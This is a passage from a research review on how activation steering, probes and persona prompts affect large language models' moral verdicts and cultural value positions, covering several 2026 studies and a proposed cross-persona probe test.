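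Incidental wording in a prompt may activate features that change the model's moral verdict. Dasdan and colleagues call this possibility a vocabulary trap, and they haven't tested it. To do so, researchers would need pairs of prompts that differ only in morally irrelevant wording. If the verdict changed, they could suppress the features that the wording had activated and check whether the verdict changed back.

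### Steering a model's response to context

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did intervene on activations, but they varied details that many people consider morally relevant. They started with dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. One variation spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family. Each of the 22 models answered every version of the final 302 dilemmas 60 times, with different question formats and option orders.

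Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. There was no clear link between how strictly a model kept to rules in the original dilemmas and how much it shifted. On average, the models responded most to consequences, but in a survey of 132 people, family ties moved answers most (12 points), followed by vivid suffering (about 10) and consequences (8). A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably predict whether it would respond to context as people do.

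For the steering experiment, Sauter and Schirmer recorded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last prompt token, with and without the added context. Their vector for each kind of context is a weighted average of the differences:

s = Σ wᵢ [h(dilemma i with context) − h(dilemma i)] / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the increase in the model's probability of breaking the rule, or zero if the probability fell. On 32 held-out dilemmas, adding the vector increased the effect of the context, and subtracting it reduced the effect to zero and then reversed it. In five of six comparisons, the strongest steering moved the verdict at least as far as a system prompt with an instruction to emphasise or ignore the context. Steering lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 points.

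Vectors therefore competed well with prompts here, although they had not for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. The most likely reason is that Sauter and Schirmer measured which of two acts the model chose, while the competing-target test measured the reasons it gave. Shi's vector also changed verdicts, which seem to be easier to change than the ethical theory behind them.

It is less clear what these vectors represent. Because the weights favour cases in which the context made the model break the rule, the vectors may contain a general push towards rule-breaking. The strongest subtraction left the model stricter than it had been without the context, which fits this explanation, but subtracting too much of a vector for context alone could also do that. Swapping the vectors between contexts would help to settle this. If the vector for family ties cancelled the effect of vivid suffering as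 well as the vector for vivid suffering did, neither would be specific to its context.

### Directions for cultural values

The same question about specificity arises in studies of culture. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried to move three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters towards the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map places countries on two axes according to their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise security, to self-expression values.

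Asking models survey questions directly worked badly. When the prompt included a detailed profile of a person from the target country, Llama refused to answer 30% of the time. The researchers therefore turned ten survey topics into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the change. The model's score is the probability it gives to the secular or self-expressive option, divided by the total probability of both options. In a check with 65 people in Vietnam, their survey answers predicted their choices in the matching dilemmas for six of the ten topics.

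To make the vector for each axis, Dang and colleagues ran the model on each dilemma twice, once with the option from each end of the axis, and averaged the differences in activation. The text didn't mention any country, so the vectors are directions for values rather than for Danish or Vietnamese culture.

The two directions were far from independent in their effects. The researchers measured this with an entanglement ratio:

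E = |movement along the other axis| / |movement along the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 would mean that the two axes could be controlled completely separately. The ratio averaged 0.77 in Gemma, 0.72 in Llama and 0.81 in Qwen, and steering along either axis moved a model along nearly the same curve on the map. Dang and colleagues note that the axes also have a correlation of 0.474 across real countries, and conclude that the models mirror a real social pattern.

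The models seem to exaggerate the correlation between the two axes. A correlation of 0.474 means that a country one standard deviation further along one axis is, on average, 0.47 standard deviations further along the other. When the models moved along one axis, they moved 0.72 to 0.81 times as far along the other, which is more than the correlation predicts if the axes have comparable scales. A single preference for the more liberal option in every dilemma would explain this better than two accurately represented dimensions of culture. The ratio doesn't show where the coupling arises. The two vectors may point in similar directions, or they may be distinct but have similar effects on later layers, as rival ethical theories do in the endorsement study.

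In all three models, adding a steering vector while prompting the model to play a person from the target country brought it closer, on average, to that country's survey position than steering or prompting alone. The researchers had chosen the steering strength to minimise that same distance on other dilemmas, so some of the closeness comes from that tuning. The combination also lowered general knowledge scores, from 61% to 53% in Gemma's worst case.

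A country's average position is also different from a moral tradition. One of the ten topics is the importance of God, but a direction computed from it wouldn't distinguish Hindu from Catholic reasons for an act. None of these studies looks inside a model for representations of Confucian, Buddhist or Islamic ethics as traditions in MacIntyre's sense, and one can't infer such representations from India's or Vietnam's average position.

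### Persona prompts against steering on a questionnaire

*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compares persona prompts and steering on the same questions. Andersen and Dichas gave six open models a Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores each foundation from 6 to 36, and compared the results with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Only three models passed an attention check based on two control questions. The other three had average scores close to the human ones, but only because their answers stayed near the middle of the scale or hardly varied with the question.

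For the models that passed, the researchers measured the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average Norwegian:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the model's five scores, μ is the human average, and Σ is the covariance of the scores among the respondents. The formula gives less weight to a deviation in a direction where the respondents differ a lot.

The main persona prompt described an adult Norwegian from a Nordic welfare society, with a moderate moral outlook typical of the population, and didn't mention the foundations. It reduced d² by 44 to 77%, from 3.65 to 2.05 in Gemma 4, from 6.26 to 2.37 in Qwen3-14B and from 11.59 to 2.69 in Qwen3-8B.

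The word "moderate" may have caused much of the shift toward the Norwegians' scores. Gemma had scored about six points above the Norwegians on both care and fairness, so any instruction to be less extreme would have brought its scores closer to theirs. A persona that kept the nationality but dropped "moderate" would better test whether the model encodes anything about Norwegian morality.

Steering did much worse. Andersen and Dichas computed each vector from a single pair of contrasting sentences and added it at layer 15. The vector for loyalty over betrayal raised Gemma's loyalty score by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. In the two Qwen models it nearly eliminated the differences between the five scores, leaving them within 0.13 points of each other.

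This is weak evidence against steering in general, because the researchers tried only one layer and chose the strength using a model that had failed the attention check. Yu and colleagues had used many vignettes for each vector and searched for the best layer, and they raised ratings steadily in nearly every case, although their vectors may not have been specific to one foundation either.

The most surprising result came when Andersen and Dichas reversed the loyalty vector to push Gemma towards betrayal. Its d² fell from 5.42 to 1.87, about as close to the Norwegians as the persona had brought it. (The comparison with the persona is inexact, because that result averages over two orders of the answer scale.) Care and fairness had each dropped by about five points, which removed most of the excess. A model can therefore move closer to a population's average without sharing its outlook.

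The persona also changed how Qwen3-8B handled the questionnaire. When the researchers reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement, the model's chance of passing the attention check was about 30% without the persona and 98% with it. So a prompted role can change how a model interprets a question as well as the values it expresses, and the five scores don't separate these effects.

### How far a prompted identity moves answers

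Purely behavioural studies show how large these shifts can be. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 12 models endorse or reject a moral value and then take the Political Compass Test, which has an economic and a social axis, each 20 points long. The models' positions after endorsing a value and after rejecting it were on average 3.1 points apart for deontology and 3.7 for utilitarianism, compared with 7.9 for care and 8.6 for fairness.

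The effect of utilitarianism depended on how the prompt introduced it. When the models saw utilitarian answers to dilemmas from history, most moved towards the economic right and social authoritarianism, with a consistency of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt only told them that they strongly endorsed utilitarianism, the consistency was 0.22. The historical examples may have added political content of their own. The role also affected the size of the shift, which was 6.1 points when a model had to choose the answer most likely to attract a utilitarian voter and 3.7 when it gave its own opinion.

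In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) generated a persona for each of 93,312 combinations of cultural attitudes. The personas covered far more of the Inglehart–Welzel map than real countries do. Greco and colleagues attribute this to variation between individuals, but their method also gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones. Each persona's profile states its attitudes explicitly, so a model can answer many questions by repeating the profile.

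Answers alone can't show which internal structure produces such shifts. A model could have a separate representation for each kind of persona, combine a few shared scales, or copy attitudes from the prompt, and in each case its answers could fall at the same points on the map. Distinguishing these possibilities requires measuring activations under more than one persona.

### Testing a moral probe across personas

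The most direct test would be to train a probe to read a model's verdicts under one persona and apply it under another. None of these studies did this, though Dang and colleagues come close. They computed one set of vectors without a persona and another while the model played a person from the target country, then applied both under that persona. The two sets moved Llama and Gemma to similar places on the map, while Qwen followed different paths for different countries. So in two of the three models, a value direction found without a persona still worked when the model had one. But this test measured steering effects, which give little evidence about whether the same activations encode a verdict under both conditions.

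A full test could use two personas that often disagree, such as a Kantian and a utilitarian. The model would judge the same acts in each role, and researchers would train a probe to predict the Kantian verdicts from the model's activations in the Kantian role. They would then apply the probe to activations from the utilitarian role, on acts not used in training, and compare its predictions with the utilitarian verdicts. They should report results separately for acts on which the personas agree and acts on which they disagree.

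| Accuracy where the personas agree | Accuracy where they disagree | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Both personas use one verdict direction and place acts differently on it |
| High | Far below 50% | The probe reads a feature of the act that matters to the Kantian, whoever is judging |
| About 50% | About 50% | The personas' verdicts lie along different directions |

Testing whether a probe detects an ethical framework requires cases where the frameworks disagree. A probe that detects broken promises would predict most Kantian verdicts, and it would also predict utilitarian verdicts well whenever breaking a promise does more harm than good. Only cases such as lying to the murderer at the door would show that the probe isn't detecting either framework.

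A simple accuracy score could still be misleading, because a persona prompt can shift all of a model's activations by roughly the same vector p, for example along the Assistant Axis. The probe's score for an activation h then changes from w·h + b to w·h + b + w·p. If w·p is large, the probe will classify every act the same way, even though it still ranks the acts correctly. Researchers should either subtract each persona's average activation before applying the probe or measure how well the probe ranks acts. They should also swap the answer labels in half of the questions so that the probe can't succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to choose.

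Gilg and colleagues found a preference direction that followed the tastes of whichever character the model was playing, which makes the pattern in the first row plausible. But liking a task is different from judging an act to be right. Even if the probe transferred perfectly, that would show only that both personas' verdicts can be read along one direction. To test whether the model uses that direction, researchers would have to steer along the Kantian probe's direction while the model answered as the utilitarian, and check whether its verdicts changed as much as they do under the same steering when it answers as the Kantian.
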